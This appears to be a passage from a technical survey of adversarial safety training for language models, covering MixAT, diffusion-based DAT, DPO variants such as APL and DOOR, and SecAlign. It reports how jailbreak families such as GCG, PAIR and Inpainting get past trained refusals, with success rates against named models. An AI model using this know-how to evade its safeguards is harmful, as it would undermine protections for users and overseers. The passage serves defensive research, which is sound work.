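Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, show how large the coverage error can be. They studied safety steering, a defence that pushes a model's activations toward refusal while it answers, without changing its weights. They fitted an existing steering method to Mistral-7B with attacks from one family, then added more families. The table gives StrongREJECT scores in percent, where lower is safer.

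| Families used to fit the defence | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 |
| All six tested | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

Including a family of attacks in the training data made that family much weaker but barely affected the others. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, may generalize better than steering. To address the limited transfer between families, Chen and colleagues simulated jailbroken activations without any attack prompts, and they report attack success rates mostly below 5% on the same six families.

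### Perturbing paraphrases

MixAT, the main method in *MIXAT*, starts from the same kind of persuasive paraphrase as PAP-AT and then searches for a continuous perturbation of it. In the notation of the min-max problem, the attacker's set is

$$N_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$ and $\epsilon$, the largest allowed size of the perturbation, is 0.075. The search takes ten gradient steps. Paraphrasing moves the starting point to a different way of asking, which reduces the coverage error, and the gradient steps reduce the search error around that point.

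For each batch, the trainer perturbs paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ and plain requests with probability $1-\alpha$. The mixing parameter $\alpha$ defaults to 0.5.

A variant called DualAT also uses paraphrases and perturbations but doesn't combine them. Its set is $R(x)\cup B(x,\epsilon)$, where $B(x,\epsilon)$ contains every perturbation of the plain request up to size $\epsilon$. Each batch contains either unperturbed paraphrases or perturbed plain requests, so the model is never trained on a perturbed paraphrase.

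The table compares these methods on Zephyr-7B. The attack columns give success rates in percent on 40 requests, and the last column gives compliance with XSTest's safe prompts.

| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Best-of-all | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed plain requests only ($\alpha=0$) | 47.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 45.6 |
| Paraphrases only (PAP-AT) | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
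| DualAT, $\alpha=0.5$ | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT, $\alpha=1$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 93.6 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on paraphrases alone or perturbations alone left the model vulnerable on about three-quarters of requests. Combining them cut that share to 22.5% or less. The most direct comparison is between PAP-AT and MixAT at $\alpha=1$, because both train only on paraphrases of harmful requests, but only MixAT perturbs them. Perturbing the paraphrases lowered the best-of-all rate from 77.5% to 12.5% and left XSTest compliance almost unchanged.

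Perturbing the paraphrases also worked better than alternating. MixAT had a lower best-of-all rate than DualAT at nine of the ten values of $\alpha$ tested, which ranged from 0.1 to 1. At $\alpha=0.1$, where only a tenth of batches contain paraphrases, the rates were 22.5% for MixAT and 47.5% for DualAT.

To explain this, the researchers compared embeddings of different attacks on a single request, which is too few to establish a general pattern. The perturbed paraphrase was the least similar to the original request and somewhat closer to a GCG prompt. For another paraphrase of the same request, the perturbation made the undefended model repeat a single word instead of giving a harmful answer, so the inner search doesn't always find a perturbation that works like a jailbreak.

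The "MixAT with GCG" model trains on 45% perturbed paraphrases, 45% perturbed plain requests and 10% perturbed GCG prompts. Adding GCG lowered the best-of-all rate on Zephyr from 15% to 7.5%, a difference of only three requests. But the rate also fell from 25% to 15% on Llama3-8B and from 15% to 5% on Qwen2.5-14B, so the improvement is probably real. MixAT with GCG takes several times more compute than MixAT alone.

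It is less clear that adding GCG increases over-refusal. XSTest compliance fell from 74% to 56.4% on Zephyr, but rose from 40% to 47.6% on Llama3-8B and from 40.4% to 46.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The score also varies a lot with the random seed. Three runs of ordinary MixAT on Zephyr gave 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%, while the best-of-all rate was 12.5% every time. Compliance showed no trend with $\alpha$ either, so the 93.6% at $\alpha=1$ may be partly luck.

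### Working backwards from a harmful answer

MixAT's paraphrases come from a list of 40 persuasion strategies, so they cover only some of the ways people phrase requests. Hu and colleagues try to cover more with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which starts with a harmful answer and generates prompts that could have led to it.

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they offer no direct way to sample a prompt given an answer. A diffusion language model learns prompts and answers together and can fill in missing text at any position, so it can hold an answer fixed and fill in the prompt before it. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) introduced this as an attack called Inpainting in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*. Three of them also worked on DAT.

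DAT turns the attack into training data as follows:

1. Take a compliant opening for each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set.
2. Sample 1,000 prompts for each opening from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model.
3. Give every prompt to the model that needs protection, and score its answers with the StrongREJECT judge.
4. Keep the 16 prompts per request that drew the most harmful answers, for a total of 1,600.
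5. Train on these prompts, with a new search for continuous perturbations at each update.

The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat{y})}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)-\log P_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid u)\big)\Big]$$

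where $D_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful answers, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model, $y_s$ is the refusal and $\theta_0$ is the weights before adversarial training. The first part contains the usual away and toward terms. The second is a retain loss that penalizes the model for answering ordinary prompts $u$ differently from before, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The allowed perturbations are so large that only the number of gradient steps, 20 for Llama-3-8B, limits the attack. Hu and colleagues also removed the loss cutoffs of earlier continuous training, which they found improved robustness.

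They tested the models on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B in percent. "Repeated request" means sending the plain request 1,000 times.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | Best-of-all | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Perturbed plain requests | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
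| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, unperturbed | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT's best-of-all rate was less than half that of MixAT with GCG, at about the same level of over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT with GCG. DAT also complied with more of XSTest's safe prompts on that model (46.4% against 38.8%), but it scored lower on the easier of two science exams (81.6% against 86.2%).

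The XSTest figures from the two papers are not comparable. The undefended Llama-3-8B complied with 66% of the prompts in Hu and colleagues' test and 98% in *MIXAT*, so the two teams must have measured compliance differently.

### Why MixAT looks strong in one paper and weak in the other

On the released Llama-3-8B trained using MixAT with GCG, the *MIXAT* researchers measured a best-of-all rate of 15%, and Hu and colleagues measured 77%. The two papers agree fairly well on the attacks they share. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests in one paper and 4% in the other, and PAIR on 7.5% and 3%. Most of the gap comes from Inpainting, which the *MIXAT* researchers did not test. When Lüdke and colleagues tested the same model, Inpainting succeeded on 88% of requests, and the five other attacks they ran succeeded on 2% or less.

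Inpainting succeeds partly because it makes many attempts. Hu and colleagues tried 1,024 prompts per request. Lüdke and colleagues give the probability that at least one of $N$ sampled prompts works as $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single prompt works. If $p$ were the same for every request, a 77% success rate with 1,024 prompts would mean $p\approx0.14\%$, or about one prompt in 700. An attack with the same $p$ but only 60 prompts, PAIR's maximum in the *MIXAT* tests, would succeed on about 8% of requests.

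The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because Best-of-N and the repeated request each had 1,000 attempts and almost never worked. They keep sending the same request, with random changes to its spelling or none, whereas Inpainting generates a new prompt each time. Hu and colleagues measured the average similarity between prompts from each method and found that Inpainting's were the most varied.

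Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This doesn't fit the method well. GCG prompts make up only a tenth of the training mix, and another model writes the paraphrases without optimizing them against the model being trained. By Hu and colleagues' definition, the paraphrases are closer to data-specific prompts. A more likely reason is that MixAT's 40 persuasion strategies leave out many ordinary phrasings.

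The comparison also favors DAT because its training prompts and the strongest test attack, Inpainting, come from the same method. LLaDA-8B is the only diffusion model Hu and colleagues list, so it probably generated both sets of prompts, though for different requests. PAP-AT similarly did very well against paraphrases. Without Inpainting, the best-of-all rate for MixAT with GCG would be between 4% (the most successful of the other four attacks) and 10% (the sum of all four). For DAT, it would be between 8% and 18%. DAT's lead in the table therefore depends on the attack family it trained on.

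That family still matters in practice because it works on many models without access to them. Lüdke and colleagues sent GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, 100 Inpainting prompts per request and succeeded on 53% of requests. GCG suffixes optimized on an open Llama model succeeded on 4%. Neither paper's main tests include the past-tense rewrites and translations that Hu and colleagues use to motivate DAT, so they don't directly show whether DAT protects against them.

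Judge errors could also inflate Inpainting's success rate, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found they did for Best-of-N. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, an attacker who got only harmless answers in 1,024 attempts would still appear to succeed on 64% of requests. Inpainting doesn't force a prompt to repeat the original request, so more of its answers may be borderline. But Lüdke and colleagues report that Inpainting also outperformed the other attacks when they used HarmBench's judge and when they varied the score that counts as harmful, so judge error is less likely to be the main cause.

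### Which parts of DAT matter

Removing the perturbations lowered Inpainting's success rate from 32% to 23%, but Best-of-N then succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 20%. Training on prompts that cover more phrasings doesn't protect a model against small distortions of those phrasings. PAP-AT showed the same pattern.

Training on more diffusion prompts per request also lowered Inpainting's success rate, from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. In the main results, which also used 16 prompts per request, Inpainting succeeded 32% of the time. The models in this experiment refused a few more safe prompts than the main DAT model, which may account for part of the difference.

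Hu and colleagues then trained one model on the 16 best of the 1,000 sampled prompts per request and another on the 16 worst. After adjusting for equal compliance, the Inpainting attack succeeded on 22% of requests against the first model and 61% against the second. Even training on one good prompt per request worked better than training on 16 bad ones. They conclude that training prompts must be data-specific, meaning likely to produce the harmful answer under the distribution of natural text.

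But the selection measures whether a prompt works on the model that the trainer wants to protect, not how natural the prompt is, and the worst prompts are the ones that fail even before training. The experiment therefore supports the simpler conclusion that a model learns little from attacks it already resists, as the Rainbow Teaming results also suggested. Showing that natural wording itself matters would require comparing diffusion prompts with equally successful prompts from another source, such as GCG.

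### Does the theorem apply to the method?

Hu and colleagues also prove that a faithful diffusion model gives a good estimate of the population risk. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average robust loss when harmful answers come from natural language and the diffusion model writes the prompts. If the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid\hat{y}),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid\hat{y})\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{then}\qquad |R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

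TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is $\varepsilon$, one distribution can be turned into the other by moving a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability between prompts. The loss has a range of $2M$, so this changes the average loss by at most $2M\varepsilon$.

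This depends on $\varepsilon$ being small, but nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ because $q$ is unknown, so the available evidence is indirect. Lüdke and colleagues found that Inpainting prompts are about as predictable to a language model as ordinary user prompts. They also compared three diffusion models and found that those trained on more text were better at breaking robust targets. LLaDA-8B, which DAT uses, was trained on about a ninth as much text as the best of the three. These results suggest that the samples resemble natural prompts, but they don't show how much of natural language the samples cover.

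Small differences also add up quickly over a long prompt. Suppose that at each position the diffusion model never produces words that make up 5% of natural usage. After 50 words, it could produce only $0.95^{50}\approx 8\%$ of natural prompts, and the distance would be at least 0.92. The theorem would then allow a gap of $1.84M$, which is only slightly tighter than the bound of $2M$ that always holds.

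Even a perfect diffusion model would not satisfy the assumption once the trainer filters its samples. Keeping the top 16 of 1,000 samples produces a new distribution whose distance from the original is about 0.984. The theorem covers only unfiltered samples, but the ablation shows that DAT needs the filter. Filtering still makes sense because the min-max problem calls for prompts that break the current model, though the method then relies on that reasoning instead of the theorem.

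DAT's training objective doesn't meet the condition on $M$ either, because log-probabilities can fall without limit. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would enforce the condition, but they removed the cutoffs that did something similar. The theorem also compares averages over unlimited samples, while DAT trains on 1,600 prompts for 100 harmful answers. More samples per answer would add phrasings but no new kinds of harm.

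A model with low population risk could still be vulnerable to attackers, because population risk is an average over natural prompts and an attacker chooses the prompt. If a phrasing makes up one in a million natural prompts, complying with it every time would barely raise the average, but anyone who found the phrasing could use it repeatedly.

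## How do preference objectives train on attack prompts?

A preference objective trains the model to prefer a safe answer over a harmful one to the same attack prompt. This single comparison replaces the separate away and toward loss terms used in R2D2 and MixAT. The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), made models harder to jailbreak in several studies, but it had no clear advantage in the most direct comparison with supervised training on refusals.

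### From a reward to a loss on two answers

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. For a prompt $x$, the trainer wants a model $P$ whose answers $y$ earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from a reference model $P_{\theta_0}$, normally the model before this stage of training:

$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

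Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift, like $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ in Anthropic's formula. This problem has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

$$P^*(y\mid x) = \frac{P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the reward-model loss from RLHF, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, the refusal $y_s$ becomes the preferred answer $y_c$ and the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ becomes the rejected one $y_r$. Substituting the formula for $r$, with the model in training in place of $P^*$, gives the DPO loss:

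$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_s-\rho_h)\big), \qquad \rho_s = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(y_s\mid x)}, \qquad \rho_h = \log\frac{P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

$Z(x)$ cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt, and the trainer no longer needs a reward model. The log-ratios $\rho_s$ and $\rho_h$ measure how much training has changed the probability of each answer. A value of 0 means no change, and a value of 2 means the answer has become about 7.4 times as probable.

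### Adding a search over prompts

Plain DPO takes each prompt as it stands in the data. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, point out that the objective has "no inner maximization over perturbations of x". Their own method infers the user's intent instead of searching for attacks. (The name stands for adaptive intent-driven preference optimization and has no connection with the IPO loss described below.)

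A trainer who wants the search can put the maximization from the min-max problem inside the DPO loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{y},y_s)\in D_h}\left[\max_{x'\in N(x)} -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_s\mid x')}{P_{\theta_0}(y_s\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x')}\right)\right]$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (APL), use a language model for the inner search. In each iteration, an attacker model writes eight variants of each of 1,024 prompts. APL then selects the variant that most favors the harmful answer, using a score based on the defending model's probabilities. The defender takes eight DPO steps on the selected variants, with the original pairs of answers. The attacker also takes eight DPO steps, with its best variant of each prompt preferred over its worst,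 so it learns to write prompts that the current defender handles badly.

### A worked example

For the attack prompt from the R2D2 example, a refusal has a 5% probability and the compliant opening has a 60% probability. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, training moves the refusal's log-ratio to +2 and the opening's to −8.

| | Start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho_s$, the refusal's log-ratio | 0 | +2 |
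| $\rho_h$, the harmful opening's log-ratio | 0 | −8 |
| $\beta(\rho_s-\rho_h)$ | 0 | 1 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| DPO gradient weight | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| Probability of the refusal | 5% | 36.9% |
| Probability of the harmful opening | 60% | 0.02% |
| Separate toward loss | 2.996 | 0.996 |
| Separate away loss (R2D2's form) | 0.916 | 0.0002 |

The loss raises the refusal's log-probability and lowers the harmful opening's, both with strength $\beta w$, where the gradient weight is $w=\sigma(-\beta(\rho_s-\rho_h))$. This weight depends on the gap between the refusal's log-ratio $\rho_s$ and the harmful opening's log-ratio $\rho_h$, not on the refusal's absolute probability.

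In the example, DPO's loss has fallen by more than half, but the model still refuses only about 37% of the time. The loss would also be 0.313 if the log-ratios were −2 for the refusal and −12 for the rejected response, although the refusal's probability would have dropped from 5% to 0.7%. With separate losses, the away term is almost zero at the end while the toward term is still 0.996, so further training would act almost entirely to make the refusal more likely.

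The refusal's contribution to the gap is also limited, because its probability can't exceed 100%. A refusal that starts at 5% has a log-ratio of at most 3. Any larger gap has to come from making the harmful answer less likely, since that answer's log-ratio can fall without limit.

A smaller $\beta$ makes training continue longer. With the same log-ratios, the weight is 0.0067 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.00005 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=1$, training on this pair would almost stop while the refusal has a probability of 37%.

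Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, make the same criticism of DPO from its gradient. Their alternative, DOOR, separates the two goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log P_\theta(y_s\mid x) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho_h)$$

The first term is ordinary supervised training on the refusal, and its gradient with respect to the refusal's log-probability always has magnitude 1. The second term lowers the harmful answer's log-probability with a gradient of magnitude $2\sigma(\beta\rho_h)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as that answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.5$, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the magnitude is 0.036 at $\rho_h=-8$. The harmful answer's log-probability therefore needs no cutoff, and lowering it doesn't weaken the training of the refusal. In the full method, the model also learns to refuse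 after the first few words of a harmful answer.

Hu and colleagues' DAT has no reference model in its away and toward terms, so neither push ever shrinks.

### Which prompt the reference model sees

In the adversarial DPO formula above, the reference model takes the attacked prompt $x'$ as input, so the penalty on drift pulls the trained model toward the original model's answer to the attack, which is often harmful. If the reference model took the plain request $x$ instead, the penalty would pull toward the original model's answer to that request, which for a safety-trained model is usually a refusal.

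The choice of prompt for the reference model also affects the search for attacks. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical. If both see the same attacked prompt, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693 for every prompt, so the search can't use it to distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. If the reference instead sees the plain request, which the original model refuses 90% of the time and begins to answer 1% of the time, an attack that changes those figures to 5% and 60% has a loss of 1.10 and a gradient weight of 0.67 from the first step.

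APL's attack score includes a parameter, $\alpha$, that moves between the two options:

$$R(x') = \log\frac{P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')}{P_\theta(y_s\mid x')} - \alpha\log\frac{P_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x')}{P_{\theta_0}(y_s\mid x')}$$

At $\alpha=1$, the highest-scoring prompt also has the highest DPO loss when the reference model is given the attack. At $\alpha=0$, the reference model doesn't affect the search. It also has no effect when it is given only the plain request, because its probabilities are then the same for every candidate.

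Wang and colleagues tested six values of $\alpha$ on Mistral-7B and had a GPT-4 model judge whether each trained model was more harmless than the original. The trained model won 65% of comparisons at $\alpha=1$, 75% at $\alpha=0$ and 83.3% at $\alpha=0.2$, the value they chose. The low win rate at $\alpha=1$ is consistent with a search that starts with no signal. The peak at 0.2 is less convincing because the win rates at 0.1 and 0.4 were both 71.7% and the test had only 60 prompts. These were ordinary red-team prompts rather than attacks on the finished model. APL's defender used the attacked prompt for its reference in every version, so the experiment tests the choice of reference prompt only for the search.

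### What the search maximizes

GCG and similar methods maximize only the probability of the target string. A search on the preference loss also favors prompts that make the refusal less likely, so it can select a different prompt. Suppose one prompt gives the harmful opening a 30% probability and the refusal 60%, while another gives them 10% and 1%. A target-string search selects the first prompt, but a preference search at $\alpha=0$ selects the second because it makes the harmful opening ten times as likely as the refusal.

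Neither choice is always right. An attacker who samples several answers would do better with the first prompt. With the second prompt, the model does something else 89% of the time. It might comply with different wording, which would make the prompt a useful training example, or it might change the subject.

A variant of APL that scored prompts with a separate reward model was less robust to plain requests than APL itself, with attack success at 22.5% compared with 11.25%. The two were about equally robust to prompts that another model had rewritten using successful examples.

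### Where the harmful answer comes from

The rejected answer can be a short compliant opening, as in R2D2, or a full answer. Length matters because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. For a ten-token opening, a log-ratio of −8 means that the average token has become 55% less likely. For a 200-token answer, the same log-ratio could mean that each token has become only 4% less likely, or that the first token has become much less likely and the rest haven't changed. Zhao and colleagues found something close to the second pattern with DPO, which changed their models' predictions mainly at the first few tokens. Supervised training that included partly harmful answers changed them more evenly.

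The source of the answers also affects how much the model can learn. APL takes its pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which the worse answer may be only slightly worse and the better one may not be a refusal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on a small set of harmful answers until it complied with harmful requests, then used it to write more such answers. These are likely to be close to what the original model would write if jailbroken.

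Preference pairs are easier to build for prompt injection. *SecAlign* (2024) puts a hostile instruction into the material that a model reads, then prefers the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to the hostile one. The pairs need no human labels because the policy clearly determines which instruction the model should follow. The preferred answer is also useful, so this training rewards refusing everything less than jailbreak training does.

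### DPO or IPO

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the same two log-ratios but gives the gap between them a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho_s-\rho_h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target gap is 5, so the loss is 25 both at the start of the worked example, when the gap is 0, and at the end, when the gap is 10. At the end, DPO would keep pushing the two answers apart, while IPO would push them back together. IPO therefore limits how far training can suppress the harmful answer, but like DPO it doesn't specify how likely the refusal should be.

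The inner search needs more care with IPO, because the loss rises on both sides of the target. If the target is 5, a prompt with a gap of −2 has a loss of 49, and a prompt with a gap of 13 has a loss of 64, even though the model already refuses the second prompt much more firmly than before. A search that maximized the loss would choose the second prompt, and training on it would make the model refuse it less firmly. Searching for the smallest gap, or for the prompt that makes the target string most likely, avoids the problem.

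CAPO is an adversarial version of IPO that trains on continuous perturbations. APL's tests include CAPO and plain DPO, but the two differ in their attacks as well as their losses, so the results don't show which loss is better.

### DPO on a fixed set of suffixes

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) defines an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "purple", which removes any doubt about what counts as harmful. GPT-3.5 generated 3,552 questions that mention purple, each with a preferred answer that avoids the word and a rejected answer that uses it.

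After DPO on these pairs, three 7-billion-parameter chat models avoided the word on every test question, but with GCG suffixes added, they used it at least 96.5% of the time. After further DPO in which half of the prompts had a suffix chosen at random from a fixed set of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both numbers), the models resisted every suffix in a held-out set from the same search. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, after this second stage and the effect on questions translated into French.

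| Model | Held-out suffixes | New suffix search | French questions, before suffix training | French questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 0 | 91.3 | 1.8 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 100 | 0.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2-chat | 0 | 92.3 | 1.4 | 26.7 |

The training pairs were correct by definition, so labelling errors can't explain the failures. The training set didn't cover the suffixes that a new search could find. The Llama 2-chat result required removing the model's chat template, which someone with the weights can do but a user of a hosted chatbot usually can't.

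The new searches were harder on some models than on others. On Llama-IT, Kim and colleagues used 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, up from 100 tokens and 500 steps before suffix training. On Vicuna, they used 100 tokens both times, and the steps fell from 1,000 to 500. These settings worked, but smaller searches might have too. Each suffix took about 12 GPU-hours on average, while an ordinary DPO run took less than one.

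The worse results in French suggest that training against suffixes can weaken other protections. Part of the drop may come from how the team chose its models. They picked the first-stage settings that gave the best results on French questions, but picked the second-stage settings by the results on suffixes and ordinary English questions.

In the same study, at the lowest learning rate, Llama-IT avoided the word on 99.7% of validation questions with $\beta=0.3$, 94.3% with $\beta=1$ and 35.2% with $\beta=3$. This fits the worked example, where a larger $\beta$ makes training on a pair fade sooner. Some settings produced models that gave gibberish or the same output every time, and the team discarded those models.

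### DPO with a trained attacker

APL's developers compared their method with plain DPO on the same Anthropic data. The table gives attack success rates (%) on HarmBench requests. "Untrained attacker" means a model rewrote the prompts without learning from the results.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Plain request | Rewritten by a model | Rewritten with successful examples | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
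| None | 56.25 | 46.25 | 43.75 | 67.50 |
| Plain DPO | 32.50 | 33.00 | 33.75 | 58.75 |
| CAPO | 33.75 | 27.50 | 40.00 | 53.75 |
| APL, untrained attacker | 31.25 | 30.50 | 37.50 | 55.00 |
| APL | 11.25 | 16.00 | 23.75 | 41.25 |

Rewriting the prompts with an untrained attacker barely improved on plain DPO. The improvement came from letting the attacker keep learning, which supports putting a search inside the objective. However, the attacker never wrote token suffixes, and GCG still succeeded on 41.25% of requests. The GCG rates appear to come from 80 requests, so the gap between APL and plain DPO would be 14 requests.

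On Llama-3-8B, which already had strong safety training, APL lowered GCG's success rate only from 16.25% to 13.75%, a difference of two requests. The success rate of the example-based rewrites fell more, from 17.5% to 6.25%.

How much APL increases over-refusal is unclear. The reported refusal rate on XSTest rose from 20% to 40.9%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to false refusals on the 250 safe prompts. But 40.9% and most of their other XSTest figures don't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 250. Nearly all of their figures match a whole number out of 450, the size of the full benchmark, which includes 200 unsafe prompts. If the rate covers all 450, a model that refused only the unsafe prompts would score 44.4%, and much of the increase could be correct refusals. Zhao and colleagues' XSTest figures have the same pattern.

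### Preference training against supervised refusals

Neither the purple study nor APL included a model trained on the same attack prompts with supervised refusals alone, so neither shows whether the preference loss itself helped.

Zhao and colleagues compared supervised refusals with DPO under the same attacks, but they trained none of their models on attack prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on ordinary instructions to preserve usefulness. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The multi-turn attack moves gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful request.

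| Training | Llama, GCG | Llama, AutoDAN | Llama, multi-turn | Gemma, GCG | Gemma, AutoDAN | Gemma, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 |
| Supervised refusals | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 |
| DOOR | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 |

DPO and supervised refusal training performed within one percentage point of each other against GCG on both models. DPO did better only against multi-turn attacks on Gemma. It did clearly worse when the attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. This attack worked on 21% of requests to the Llama model after DPO, compared with 7.1% after supervised training. The comparison may be uneven, because the supervised model was trained to refuse after such openings and the results table doesn't show whether the DPO model was.

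DOOR, which combines supervised refusals with a separate term that pushes the model away from the harmful answer, beat both against GCG and AutoDAN. This suggests that the harmful answer is useful in training but that DPO's single comparison isn't the best way to use it. Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful internal activations, did better still on Llama-3-8B, where GCG succeeded on 4.5% of requests, AutoDAN on none, and the multi-turn attack on 21.3%.

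SecAlign is the best evidence for preference training, though it defends against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. An earlier defence, StruQ, uses similar markers to separate trusted instructions from other text, but trains on injected prompts without a preference loss. According to Pandya and colleagues, both defences cut the success rate of hand-written injections to near zero, but only SecAlign did the same for GCG. Their own attack later succeeded against SecAlign where GCG had failed, so the GCG result had made the preference loss look more effective than it was.

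*Reasoning-to-Defend* has a cleaner test of a contrastive loss, although the loss compares safety labels instead of whole answers. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, a method unrelated to R2D2, trained chat models to reason before answering and to label each step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. Supervised training on reasoning written by a stronger model already teaches the labels. The extra loss is

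$$-\log\sigma\big(\log P_\theta(t^+\mid \cdot) - \log P_\theta(t^-\mid \cdot)\big)$$

where $t^+$ is the correct label and $t^-$ the opposite one. This is DPO's form with $\beta=1$ and no reference model.

The researchers trained four models with and without this loss, then tested each version on 100 harmful requests using the same attacks, which they had prepared on other models. On average, adding the loss cut PAIR's success rate from 12.8% to 4.0%, GCG's from 9.0% to 1.8%, and that of hand-written jailbreaks from 24.0% to 14.5%. Most of the improvement against PAIR and GCG came from Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate stayed at 1% and GCG's rose from 1% to 2%.

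This is a fair comparison with supervised training under equal attacks, but only for attacks that were not adapted to either version. It also doesn't show that contrasting the correct label with the wrong one caused the result. The extra loss also greatly increases the label's weight in training, because the label is only one of many tokens in a reasoning step. Giving the label the same extra weight in the supervised loss would show whether the contrast adds anything.

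## Does the trained model still refuse once it has begun to comply?

A trained model often fails to refuse a harmful request once it has begun to comply. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, distinguish safe entry, the ability to refuse from the first word of the answer, from recovery, the ability to refuse after starting to comply. Most tests measure safe entry, because a safety-trained model seldom begins to comply without an attack. Recovery matters once an attacker has got the model to begin complying, which is the immediate goal of a suffix search.

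### Refusals that are only a few words deep

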